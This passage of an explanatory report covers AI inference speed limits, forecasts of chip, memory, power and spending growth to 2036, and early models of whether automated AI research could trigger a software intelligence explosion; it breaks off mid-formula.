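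Larger models need several chips. Suppose a model with 100 GB of active weights runs on eight H100s, each of which reads 3.35 TB a second. Together they take about 3.7 milliseconds to read the weights once. The chips also have to combine their results as they work through the layers. If they do this 200 times per token and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, that adds 2 milliseconds. The total is 5.7 milliseconds per token, or about 175 tokens a second.

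Ten times the memory bandwidth would cut the reading time to 0.37 milliseconds, but the 2 milliseconds of exchanges would remain. The speed would rise only to about 420 tokens a second, and even infinitely fast memory would give no more than 500. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which comes from an argument the computer designer Gene Amdahl made in 1967. If an improvement makes a share p of a job s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

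1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In the example, reading takes 65% of the time (p = 0.65) and becomes 10 times as fast (s = 10), so the whole job becomes 2.4 times as fast.

Using more chips also helps only up to a point, as Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, shows. In a simple version of Erdil's model, the time per token on N chips is

R/N + D × (√N − 1)

R is the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and D reflects the delay in exchanges. Extra chips share the reading but make each exchange slower, because more chips take part. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, R is 42 milliseconds on H100s and D is 0.64. The model runs fastest on 26 chips, which spend 1.6 milliseconds per token reading weights and 2.6 milliseconds on exchanges, for a speed of 234 tokens a second.

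### What speed costs

Processing many users' requests together makes each token far cheaper but slows the reply to each user. At Erdil's rental price of $2 an hour per H100, serving one user on the eight chips in the example costs about $25 per million tokens. With 100 users, each exchange carries more data and takes about 16 microseconds longer. Each user gets about 110 tokens a second instead of 175, but the cost falls to about 40 cents per million tokens.

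The trade-off can be even steeper near the top speed. In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) modelled a system of 128 chips running Llama 3 70B. In their model, slowing each user's output by 7%, from 2,059 tokens a second to 1,913, let the system generate nearly 30 times as many tokens for the same power.

Sharing chips among users saves less money when the text is long. A model stores intermediate results about the text so far, and the chips have to read each user's results separately for every new token. For Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, Erdil calculates that 100,000 tokens of text produce 36 GB of these results per user. Reading them costs about $6 per million new tokens, however many users share the chips.

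Companies that run chatbots have had little reason to pay for top speed. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), interactive services typically aim for 10 to 20 tokens a second, which is faster than people read. But nobody reads most of what an AI agent writes while it works, so a faster model finishes the task sooner. Some customers will pay a lot for that. The blogger Willison notes that a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast cost $225 per million output tokens for long inputs, compared with $37.50 at normal speed. OpenAI charges only twice the normal price for a similar speed-up of its GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the software company Appwrite.

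### Making the sequence shorter

Chips read fewer weights when a model has fewer active parameters. In a sparse model, they can skip the experts that a token does not use, but different users' tokens need different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, a batch of 100 tokens will need about 96% of the experts, so the chips can skip very few.

Developers can also have a small, fast model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. Checking is faster than writing because the draft already supplies the earlier tokens, so the large model can check every position at once. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects, and replaces that one. The acceptance rule guarantees that any given text is as likely to appear as if the large model had written alone. If the small model drafts four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields about three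 tokens on average. If the small model also takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, drafting would raise the speed in the example from 175 tokens a second to about 370.

A third approach is to keep the weights in memory on the chip itself, which is much faster than separate memory but takes up a lot of silicon. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Groq 3 chips read about 150 TB a second, about 45 times as fast as an H100, but that each holds only 500 MB, so the model in the example would need 200 of them. Cerebras, another chip maker, makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer, with 44 GB of memory. Amdahl's law limits these designs too. An earlier Groq chip had 24 times the bandwidth of an H100, but Erdil found that it served models only two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia's ordinary chips.

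Estimates of how fast a large model could run differ mainly because they assume different delays when chips exchange data. Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips with current memory could run Llama 3.1 405B, a large dense model, at 776 tokens a second. Erdil's maximum for the same model on H100s is 122 tokens a second, even with drafting. Davies and colleagues assume 1.5 microseconds per exchange, based on specialised hardware, while Erdil uses the delays of Nvidia's software, which start at 6.8 microseconds. At 10 microseconds, Davies and colleagues' formula gives about 220 tokens a second. They expect new kinds of memory and faster exchanges to allow 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second, but think that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or better algorithms.

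### Speeds in 2026

The fastest services already generate several hundred tokens a second with large models and several thousand with small ones. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that runs on Cerebras chips at up to 14 times the standard speed. The table compares its speed with that of Anthropic's best public model, taken from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, and with Nvidia's own measurements of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

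| Model and hardware | Tokens per second for one user | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | August 2026 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on eight H200s (8-bit, four users) | 61 | May 2026 | Nvidia |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 103 | November 2026 | Artificial Analysis |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four B300s (4-bit, one user) | 139 | May 2026 | Nvidia |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast on Cerebras | up to 750 | August 2026 | OpenAI |
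| Gemma 4 31B on Cerebras | 882 | August 2026 | Pixel Magazine |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 | 3,400 | August 2026 | Pixel Magazine |

Gemma 4 31B is a small model from Google, so its speeds are weak evidence of how fast Groq 3 could run a frontier model. A full rack of 256 Groq 3 chips has 128 GB of memory, less than half as much as a single Nvidia Rubin chip.

Generating tokens faster does not speed up a whole task by the same factor. Cerebras tested Ultrafast on office tasks such as legal briefs and financial models, and *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports that the model finished them 5.6 times as fast. If it really generated tokens 14 times as fast, Amdahl's law implies that token generation had taken 88% of the original time. Other work, such as running programs, would account for the remaining 12% and would limit the speed-up to about 8.7 times even if the model generated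 tokens instantly.

The time a system takes also depends on how many tokens it writes. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 takes 44 minutes per task, compared with a median of 13 minutes for similar models, partly because it writes almost four times as many tokens.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

Programs used to run faster every year without being changed, because processors' clocks, which set how many steps they take per second, kept speeding up. The speed at which a processor carries out a single sequence of instructions grew 52% a year in the 1980s but only 3% a year by 2018, according to figures from the computer scientists John Hennessy and David Patterson cited in Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. At those rates, the time it takes for speed to double rose from 20 months to 23 years.

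Heat was the main reason. The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and the clock speed. When engineers halved a transistor's length and width, they could fit four times as many into the same area, halve the capacitance and voltage, and double the clock speed, all without the chip giving off more heat per square millimetre. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, when lowering the voltage further would have made transistors leak too much current. At a fixed voltage, the other changes would produce four times as much heat per square millimetre.

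Chip makers therefore kept clock speeds at a few billion cycles a second and used the extra transistors to add units that work in parallel. The H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, slower than a good desktop processor from 2004. AI arithmetic suits such chips because it is easy to split up, but most of the gain is in total output rather than the speed of a single system. Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does 16-bit arithmetic about eight times as fast as its V100 of 2017, but in Erdil's model the top speed of Llama 3 70B rose only from 105 to 152 tokens a second between the two chips.

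### Comparisons with people

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so Claude Fable 5.2 writes about 4,600 words a minute. People read silently at about 240 words a minute and speak at about 150, so the model writes roughly 20 times as fast as people read and 30 times as fast as they speak. For GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, the figures are about 140 times and 225 times.

Comparisons with neurons produce much larger numbers. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, while a chip's clock ticks about 2 billion times, or ten million times as often. But a model needs millions of ticks to write one token. In the worked example, a token takes 5.7 milliseconds, slightly longer than the gap between two firings of a fast neuron. If each of the 200 exchanges counts as one step, a step takes 29 microseconds, which is about 170 times as fast as the neuron. Even that ratio is a poor measure of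 thinking speed, because a brain has tens of billions of neurons working at once and nobody knows how many of the model's steps are worth one firing of a neuron.

Comparing words per minute can also mislead, because people do much of their thinking without words, while reasoning models write out a lot of theirs, including the dead ends. In METR's tests, agents finished tasks only several times faster than people, a much smaller advantage than they have in writing speed.

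### Many copies or one fast thinker

Many copies can replace one fast thinker when they do not have to wait for one another. They can search different parts of a program for bugs or try different approaches to a proof. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a computer can check the answers, 500 independent attempts have a 99% chance of finding a correct one.

Copies cannot divide up work in which each step depends on the one before, such as a long argument, a negotiation, or a search for a fault where each test determines the next. Suppose a job takes a million tokens, 10% of which the model has to write in order. One copy at 100 tokens a second needs 2.8 hours. A thousand perfectly coordinated copies need about 17 minutes, and so do a million. A single copy running 7.5 times as fast needs 22 minutes, and a thousand copies at that speed need just over two minutes.

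Research involves both kinds of work. OpenAI's researchers commonly run a batch of experiments overnight and look at the results in the morning. The company expects Ultrafast to allow several rounds in a working day, although the experiments also take time.

Checking work along the way makes copies much more useful. Suppose a task has ten stages and a copy gets each stage right half the time. A complete run succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so with a thousand separate copies, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 62%. If a computer can check each stage before the next begins, ten copies are enough for a 99% chance. But the stages still have to happen in order, and only a faster model would shorten each one.

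When a job can be split, running several copies at normal speed is usually cheaper than running one faster, because the price per token stays the same. The fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much per token for 2.5 times the speed. Enough normal-speed copies can finish a job as quickly as the fast version, but only if more than 60% of the job can be split.

These calculations assume copies fail independently, but copies of one model often fail at the same tasks. For example, more copies of GPT-5 would probably not have solved the two-hour tasks that it failed on every attempt.

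## How much more computing power could there be by 2030 and by 2036?

The number of copies a company can run and the size of the models it can train depend on how many chips exist. Even if companies stopped increasing their spending on chips now, the world would have at least five times as much AI computing power by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. If sales grew 2.5× in 2026, in line with the recent trend, the total is now about 53 million. If spending then stayed flat and computing power per dollar grew 1.22× to 1.49× a year, the total would reach 275 to 450 million by the end of 2030.

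If sales instead kept growing 2.5× a year, the total would reach 2.2 billion, about 40 times today's. That is unlikely because chip supply limits growth now, electricity would limit it from about 2028, and money would probably run short by 2030 unless AI greatly increased economic growth.

### Chips and memory

According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, the big cloud companies would spend even more if chip makers could supply them. Most of the chips come from TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures them for Nvidia, Google and others. Park's Korean article *TSMC: No Sign at All of Slowing Chip Demand* (2026) reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The company had checked whether its customers would have the money, buildings and electricity to use the chips, and still found that demand exceeded supply. TSMC would lose a lot of money on factories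 that nobody needed, which gives it a reason not to exaggerate demand as suppliers like to do. In October it raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% and left its investment budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

Factories print many chips at once on silicon discs called wafers. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) reports that TSMC could be processing 180,000 wafers a month with its 3-nanometre technology by early in the fourth quarter of 2026, and nearly 100,000 with its newer 2-nanometre technology by the end of the year. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that TSMC expects capacity for 2-nanometre chips and their successors to grow 70% a year. If the speed of each square millimetre of chip also rose 35% a year, as a commenter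 on the forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* assumes, computing output would multiply by about 2.3 each year, close to the present rate.

That calculation is optimistic because the 70% applies only to TSMC's newest production lines. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10% a year. The supply of AI chips was able to grow much faster because they took over capacity from phones and other products. The same commenter put AI's share of TSMC's most advanced capacity at 5 to 10% in 2025. According to SemiAnalysis figures that The Decoder reported in March 2026, AI will use about 86% of the 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, leaving little to take over.

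New factories will increase supply, but not soon. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese report *TSMC Earnings Call*, says TSMC has nearly 25 building projects under way and will invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. Analysts expect about $75 billion in 2027. A 3-nanometre factory that the company announced in October should start volume production in the first half of 2028, so decisions made now will hardly affect supply before then.

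Packaging, which joins processors to their memory on a shared base, held back production in earlier years but is becoming less scarce. TrendForce expected the gap between demand and capacity to narrow from about 20% to 10% by the end of 2026, and the severe shortage to start easing by 2027.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside an AI processor, will probably stay scarce for longer. It takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves less memory for phones and laptops. SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia, expects the shortage to peak in 2027 and last through 2030 (TechSpot, *SK Hynix predicts memory crunch will peak in 2027*, 2026). Long-term contracts already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026).

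*Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that investors fear record spending on data centres will end in an oversupply of memory. SK Hynix's shares have lost about half their value since mid-2026. The contracts make a shortage through 2028 more likely than a glut. After that, the outcome depends mostly on whether AI companies keep increasing their orders, which memory makers cannot know.

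### Electricity, building sites and local opposition

At the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts, as much as New York State uses at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so if newly sold computing capacity kept growing 2.5× a year, the power needed to run each year's new chips would grow about 1.8×. The chips sold in 2027, 2028 and 2029 would need roughly 60, 110 and 200 gigawatts respectively.

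SemiAnalysis expected more than 50 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity in 2027, so electricity supply can roughly keep up with chips for another year. Adding 200 gigawatts in one year would be far harder, since the world will use only about 3,000 gigawatts of electricity on average in 2030. On these figures, electricity would start to limit growth in 2028 or 2029.

According to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*, Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts. It thought companies would find enough chips and capital but might run short of power. By December its researchers argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Developers can build gas generators or solar panels with batteries instead of waiting for the grid, and they can split a training run across several sites.

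Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, predicted that the largest training run of 2030 would use about 10²⁹ FLOP and 10 gigawatts. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months and is now close to one gigawatt. At that rate, one site would reach 10 gigawatts in the second half of 2029. The paper underestimated AI's total electricity use. It predicted that AI data centres would use 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, an average of about 36 gigawatts, but they had nearly that much capacity within months of its publication.

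The largest data centre has also grown as fast as expected so far. In September 2024 the record was about 100,000 H100-equivalents. In November 2026 it was 1.5 million, at SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI calculated in June that the record had been doubling every seven months, and Colossus 2 fits that trend.

The sites now under construction are too small to sustain that pace. It would bring the record to about 6 million by January 2028, but the largest site due by then, Meta's Hyperion, will have 3.7 million. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so few unannounced projects could close the gap in time. The growth of single sites will therefore probably slow within about a year, although companies can still combine several sites.

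Local opposition limits capacity mainly by getting permits refused, so refusals now would mostly reduce the capacity that opens from about 2029. The freeze on permits in Texas could affect capacity opening in 2028. A company refused a permit in one county can apply in another, which might delay it by months. If many states stopped issuing permits at once, opposition could limit growth before the supply of generators did.

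### Money

Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. If worldwide spending grew at that rate from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $5 trillion in 2030. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, investment by five of these companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders.

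For now, AI companies are willing to pay for more computing power. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in August Epoch AI concluded from the company's plans that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expansion. By late November, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Money may not limit growth until 2029 or 2030 if revenues keep rising, but it could within months if they disappoint, because companies can cancel orders much faster than they can build.

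The two companies can also grow by using a larger share of the world's AI chips, but that source of growth will run out. Together they used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their computing power grew 4× a year and the world's grew 3×, their share would rise from 20% to about 80% in five years. If the world's grew 2.5×, this would take only three years, until the end of 2028. Once they reached that share, they could grow only about as fast as the world total. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up 4× growth beyond that point would require the world to more than double its investment in AI every year.

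### Longer projects

In 2025 Epoch AI argued that growth would slow for another reason, which is that larger projects take longer:

| Investment by one laboratory | What it has to obtain | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
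| $30 billion | More equipment in existing chip factories | about 2 years |
| $300 billion | New chip factories | 4 to 5 years |

Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for a much larger one, so longer projects mean fewer rounds in a decade. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to a project's lead time. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of computing at the time, and at its growth rate of 2.2× a year it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Because the delays accumulate, Epoch AI expected longer lead times to push that date back to about 2035.

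Events since then have mostly pointed the other way. OpenAI's spending growth has risen from 2.2× to 3× a year. Epoch AI had expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it to be more than twice the size of Colossus 2 by January 2028. TSMC's newest 3-nanometre factory should take less than two years from announcement to volume production, although TSMC is adding it to a site where it already builds.

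The argument was wrong about 2026 partly because investors paid for the next round before the last one had earned its money back, which is possible while revenue is growing several-fold a year. But the lead times are real, and 3-nanometre chips are in short supply because demand has grown faster than factory capacity. The argument could still be right about the years when AI companies need whole new factories.

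### The case for a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* first estimates how fast the computing systems that train frontier models are growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 A100s, and Nesov expected its site in Abilene, Texas, to match about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. That would be a 160-fold increase in speed in four years, or 3.55× a year. Better chips account for about 1.4× a year, and larger budgets account for the rest.

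If costs keep rising as they have, a leading training system would cost about $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure barely plausible, and the second impossible unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Training systems would become about 2,000 times as fast between 2022 and 2028. Once budgets stop growing, speed would increase by only 1.4× a year, so the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050.

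Nesov also expects a shortage of text. Sparse models need more data than dense ones at the same compute. Nesov estimates that the ideal training set for a very sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 1,400 trillion tokens, while the largest published training sets in 2025 had about 40 trillion. Repeating text about five times works nearly as well as using new text, but repeating it dozens of times does not. Epoch AI agrees that human-written public text could run out before 2030, but expects machine-written data, images and video to fill the gap. This is plausible because developers already rely heavily on machine-written data for tasks with checkable answers.

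Nesov's forecast has done well so far. In June, Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach about a million H100-equivalents in November 2026, almost exactly what Nesov had predicted a year and a half earlier. The forecast for 2028 looks less likely. A $140 billion system would be as fast as about 15 million H100s, four times as fast as Hyperion, so it would have to combine several of the largest sites.

A commenter objected that Nesov's method ignores profit margins. When demand weakens, Nvidia would have to lower its prices, and the same budget would buy more chips. Nesov replied that margins make up at most about 60% of the cost of a training system, so removing them entirely would save under three of the 22 years. The commenter estimated growth from supply instead. After the slowdown, chip production would grow 1.3× a year and each chip's speed for its size would grow 1.2×, for a combined 1.56×.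 Nesov's figure is 1.4×, so the two estimates are much closer to each other than to today's 5× growth in training compute.

Progress in AI might not slow as soon as growth in computing power does. Another commenter expected a delay of two or three years, because developers need time to learn how to use new computing power well. By that estimate, if computing growth slowed sharply in 2029, the effect on capabilities would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

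### Three scenarios to 2036

Ten more years of 5× growth would multiply training compute by about ten million. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49× a year, a dollar will buy 54 times as much computing in 2036 as in 2026. At 1.22× a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale, it will buy seven times as much. Even at the faster rate, spending on the largest run would have to rise 180,000-fold. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $700 million at a rental price of $2 per H100-hour, and a 180,000-fold increase would bring that to about $130 trillion in 2036, roughly the world's yearly economic output.

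The scenarios below start from a run of 10²⁷ FLOP at the end of 2026, the informal estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They differ in how fast chips improve and in how long companies keep raising their budgets.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in price-performance | 1.22× | 1.4× | 1.49× |
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 2× until the end of 2028, then none | 2.35× until the end of 2029, then 1.1× | 3.5× until the end of 2030, then 1.2× |
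| Yearly growth in energy efficiency | 1.2× | 1.4× | 1.54× |
| Largest run at the end of 2030 (FLOP) | 9 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Largest run at the end of 2036 (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³¹ |
| Cost of the 2036 run | $3 billion | $18 billion | $310 billion |
| Yearly growth in training compute after 2030 | 1.2× | 1.5× | 1.8× |
| Chips reach the estimated efficiency ceiling | after 2050 | about 2040 | about 2036 |

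In every scenario, training compute grows less than 2× a year after 2030. Different assumptions would change the final figures by large factors, but to sustain 5× annual growth through the 2030s, companies would need to increase their already very large budgets by 3.4× to 4.1× every year.

The slow scenario is probably too slow. Colossus 2 could already do a training run of 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months at 40% of its 8-bit speed. The largest runs would stay that small until 2030 only if companies prioritized experiments and serving customers, as they have recently, or if a financial crash or a law prevented larger runs.

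The fast scenario depends on AI earning enough to justify a single training run that costs $310 billion. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how that could happen. As AI automates more work, the economy grows, and part of the extra output pays for chips that let AI automate even more. But one version of the model implies that the world should already be investing $25 trillion in AI, about 25 times what it spends now, so the model is a poor guide to what investors will do.

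Epoch AI's forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 lies between the middle and fast scenarios. Reaching it would require growth of about 3× per year from now on. The forecast is a reasonable central estimate, given the orders companies have already placed for 2027 and 2028. For 2036, the middle scenario seems most likely unless AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

The limit on chips' energy efficiency matters mainly in the fast scenario. By the central estimate, chips could become about 140 times as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, so a three-month run of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP would need about 35 gigawatts. At the low end of the range, they could become only ten times as efficient, and the same run would need about 450 gigawatts, nearly as much as the United States uses on average. In that case, a shortage of electricity would end the fast scenario several years before 2036.

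*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) gives a more pessimistic estimate. It puts the practical minimum for ordinary chips at about 100 femtojoules (quadrillionths of a joule) per operation, a level those chips would reach around 2030. It cites Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu for this figure, but their central estimate for 16-bit arithmetic is about 3 femtojoules. The 3-femtojoule estimate is better supported because it comes from an explicit calculation of the energy used in switching and wiring.

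### What could beat the trend?

New hardware has to be close to production now to matter much by 2036. TSMC plans to start using the next generation of chip-printing machines, High-NA EUV, only in 2030, when it expects them to be mature and cheap enough. Its next manufacturing process, A14, should enter trial production in 2027 and volume production in 2028. Both are improvements to methods the company already knows, and a design that needs new materials and new software will take longer.

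**Stacked chips and larger packages** are the furthest along. TSMC already makes packages five times as large as the biggest single piece of silicon its machines can print, and is developing packages nine and 14 times the size of that piece. It also plans packages with 24 stacks of HBM in 2029, three times as many as a Blackwell chip has. More memory close to the processor reduces the time that arithmetic units sit idle waiting for data. Larger packages improve price-performance less, because a package with twice as much silicon costs more to make and gives off more heat.

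**Optical links** carry data between chips as light. At the newest data rates, copper wires work over less than a metre, according to Borecraft's blog post *TSMC’s silicon photonics capacity is the next AI bottleneck*, so companies that want hundreds of chips to act as one need another kind of link. The post names Broadcom and Nvidia as TSMC's first customers for the technology. Optical links could let training runs grow larger before they lose efficiency, but they do not make the calculations themselves more efficient.

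The 1.49× trend probably already includes both technologies. Nesov argues more generally that past hardware progress consisted largely of one-off inventions, so adding the next few to the trend is likely to count them twice.

**Computing in memory** would reduce the energy used to move data. A grid of memory cells stores the model's parameters as electrical conductances. When the chip applies voltages to the rows, each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents add up along the columns, so the grid multiplies and adds without fetching the parameters. Precision is difficult to achieve because cells vary and drift over time. Converting the currents back into digital numbers also takes energy. IBM's research chip HERMES performs between 2.5 and 9.8 trillion operations per joule, depending on precision, while Katti and colleagues list the H100 at 5.65 trillion.

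**Neuromorphic chips** imitate the brain, with circuits that exchange brief pulses only when there is a signal to send. The most efficient one that Katti and colleagues list, Intel's Loihi 2, performs about 15 trillion operations per joule, under three times their figure for the H100. The H100 figure, however, includes multiplications by zero that the H100 skips. Without them, Loihi 2 is about five times as efficient. But Loihi 2 is tiny, and matching one H100's total speed would take more than a hundred of them.

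Software is the larger obstacle. Networks that work with pulses are hard to train, and the programming tools are immature. Katti and colleagues think neuromorphic chips are unlikely to work alongside Nvidia's in data centres in the near term, and recommend using them in drones, sensors and robots instead. The history of TrueNorth, the neuromorphic chip IBM presented in 2014, supports their caution. Twelve years later, the chip has reached the end of its life and data centres still run on ordinary processors.

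**Reversible computing**, which includes adiabatic circuits that recover some of their energy, could in principle get past the energy-efficiency limit of ordinary chips. It exists only in small test circuits. These circuits save the most energy when they run slowly, so a data centre would need many more of them for the same output. That isn't worthwhile while a chip costs about ten times as much as the electricity it uses. It would become attractive if chips became very cheap or electricity very scarce, which may not happen before the late 2030s.

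**AI-designed chips** could arrive soonest, because they need no new physics. Google has used AI to arrange the components of several generations of its own AI chips. Better design tools could shorten the time between generations and find savings in the control circuits, which take up far more of a chip than the arithmetic does. But new designs have to wait for factory capacity, and AI cannot yet do much to speed up factory construction. Faster design would therefore help sustain the price-performance trend, and perhaps improve on it somewhat, but would not end the shortage of wafers.

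### A forecast from 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, predicted that computer hardware would become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient and energy-efficient within 15 years. They expected most of the gain to come from chip design, because transistors were reaching the limits of semiconductor physics and had no real successor. Sanders, who worked at OpenAI, had studied possible transistor replacements as a physicist.

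The forecast of a hundredfold gain in 15 years implies that hardware improves 1.36× a year, or 2.5× in three years. So far, it has been somewhat too pessimistic about cost. Epoch AI has measured a gain of 1.49× a year since 2023, which means a dollar buys about 3.3 times as much computing power after three years. If that continued, the hundredfold gain would come in late 2034 instead of 2038, and the total gain after 15 years would be about 400-fold. The forecast has been too optimistic about energy, since a GB200 is only about 1.5 times as energy-efficient as an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Three years is a short test, though, and one generation with high prices could bring the cost trend back to 1.36×.

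Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the forecast to argue that AGI would probably remain too expensive. They gave a 16% chance that running it would cost less than $25 an hour per human equivalent by 2043, assuming that researchers had invented it. But they were far less certain about how much computing AGI needs than about chips. They thought there was an 80% chance that it needs between one ten-thousandth of the brain's computing and 10,000 times as much as the brain. They also noted that AGI might need as few as 100,000 wafers or as many as a billion. At 180,000 wafers a month, TSMC's 3-nanometre lines would take less than three weeks to produce 100,000 wafers and about 460 years to produce a billion.

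## Could AI that does AI research get round a shortage of computing power?

If the supply of chips grows more slowly after 2030, better algorithms could still make AI more capable on existing chips. Today a few thousand people at the leading companies look for those algorithms. If AI systems did the research, a company could run far more AI researchers than the number of people it could hire, and those systems would improve their successors. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The result would be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating even though the number of chips stays the same.

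AI could provide a very large research workforce. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of research skills, models wrote about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

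### When progress feeds on itself

Most analyses of this feedback use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in the whole economy. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how little compute it needs for a given ability, and let E be research effort. The speed of improvement, dA/dt, is then proportional to

E^λ × A^(1−β)

Here λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research, and β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). It rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the return to research,

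r = λ / β

is above 1. In practical terms, r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles.

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, in which each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With λ = 0.7 and β = 1, each doubling would take 23% longer than the last, so AI would still improve AI, but more and more slowly.

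The formula can't hold for long when r is above 1, because in the example infinitely many doublings would fit into 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below 1, but say nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### How high is r?

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with existing estimates of algorithmic progress. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, but the intervals for the other two fields start at 0.7 and 0.4.

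Paper counts are a poor measure of effort. For instance, language models use residual connections, an idea that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind those models. The estimates also imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress (λ above 1), which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration in the example would take almost two years.

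Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7× a year and its staff 2.3×. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, total research inputs grew about 3.2× a year. Algorithmic efficiency grew about 3×, which gives an r of roughly 0.96.

### Experiments need chips

Both methods cover years in which researchers had more chips every year. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers would grow, but they would have to test their ideas on the same chips as before. How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If the price of compute falls by 1% relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Labour can largely replace compute when σ is above 1, but each is of limited use without the other when σ is below 1.

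With labour L and compute K weighted equally, research output is

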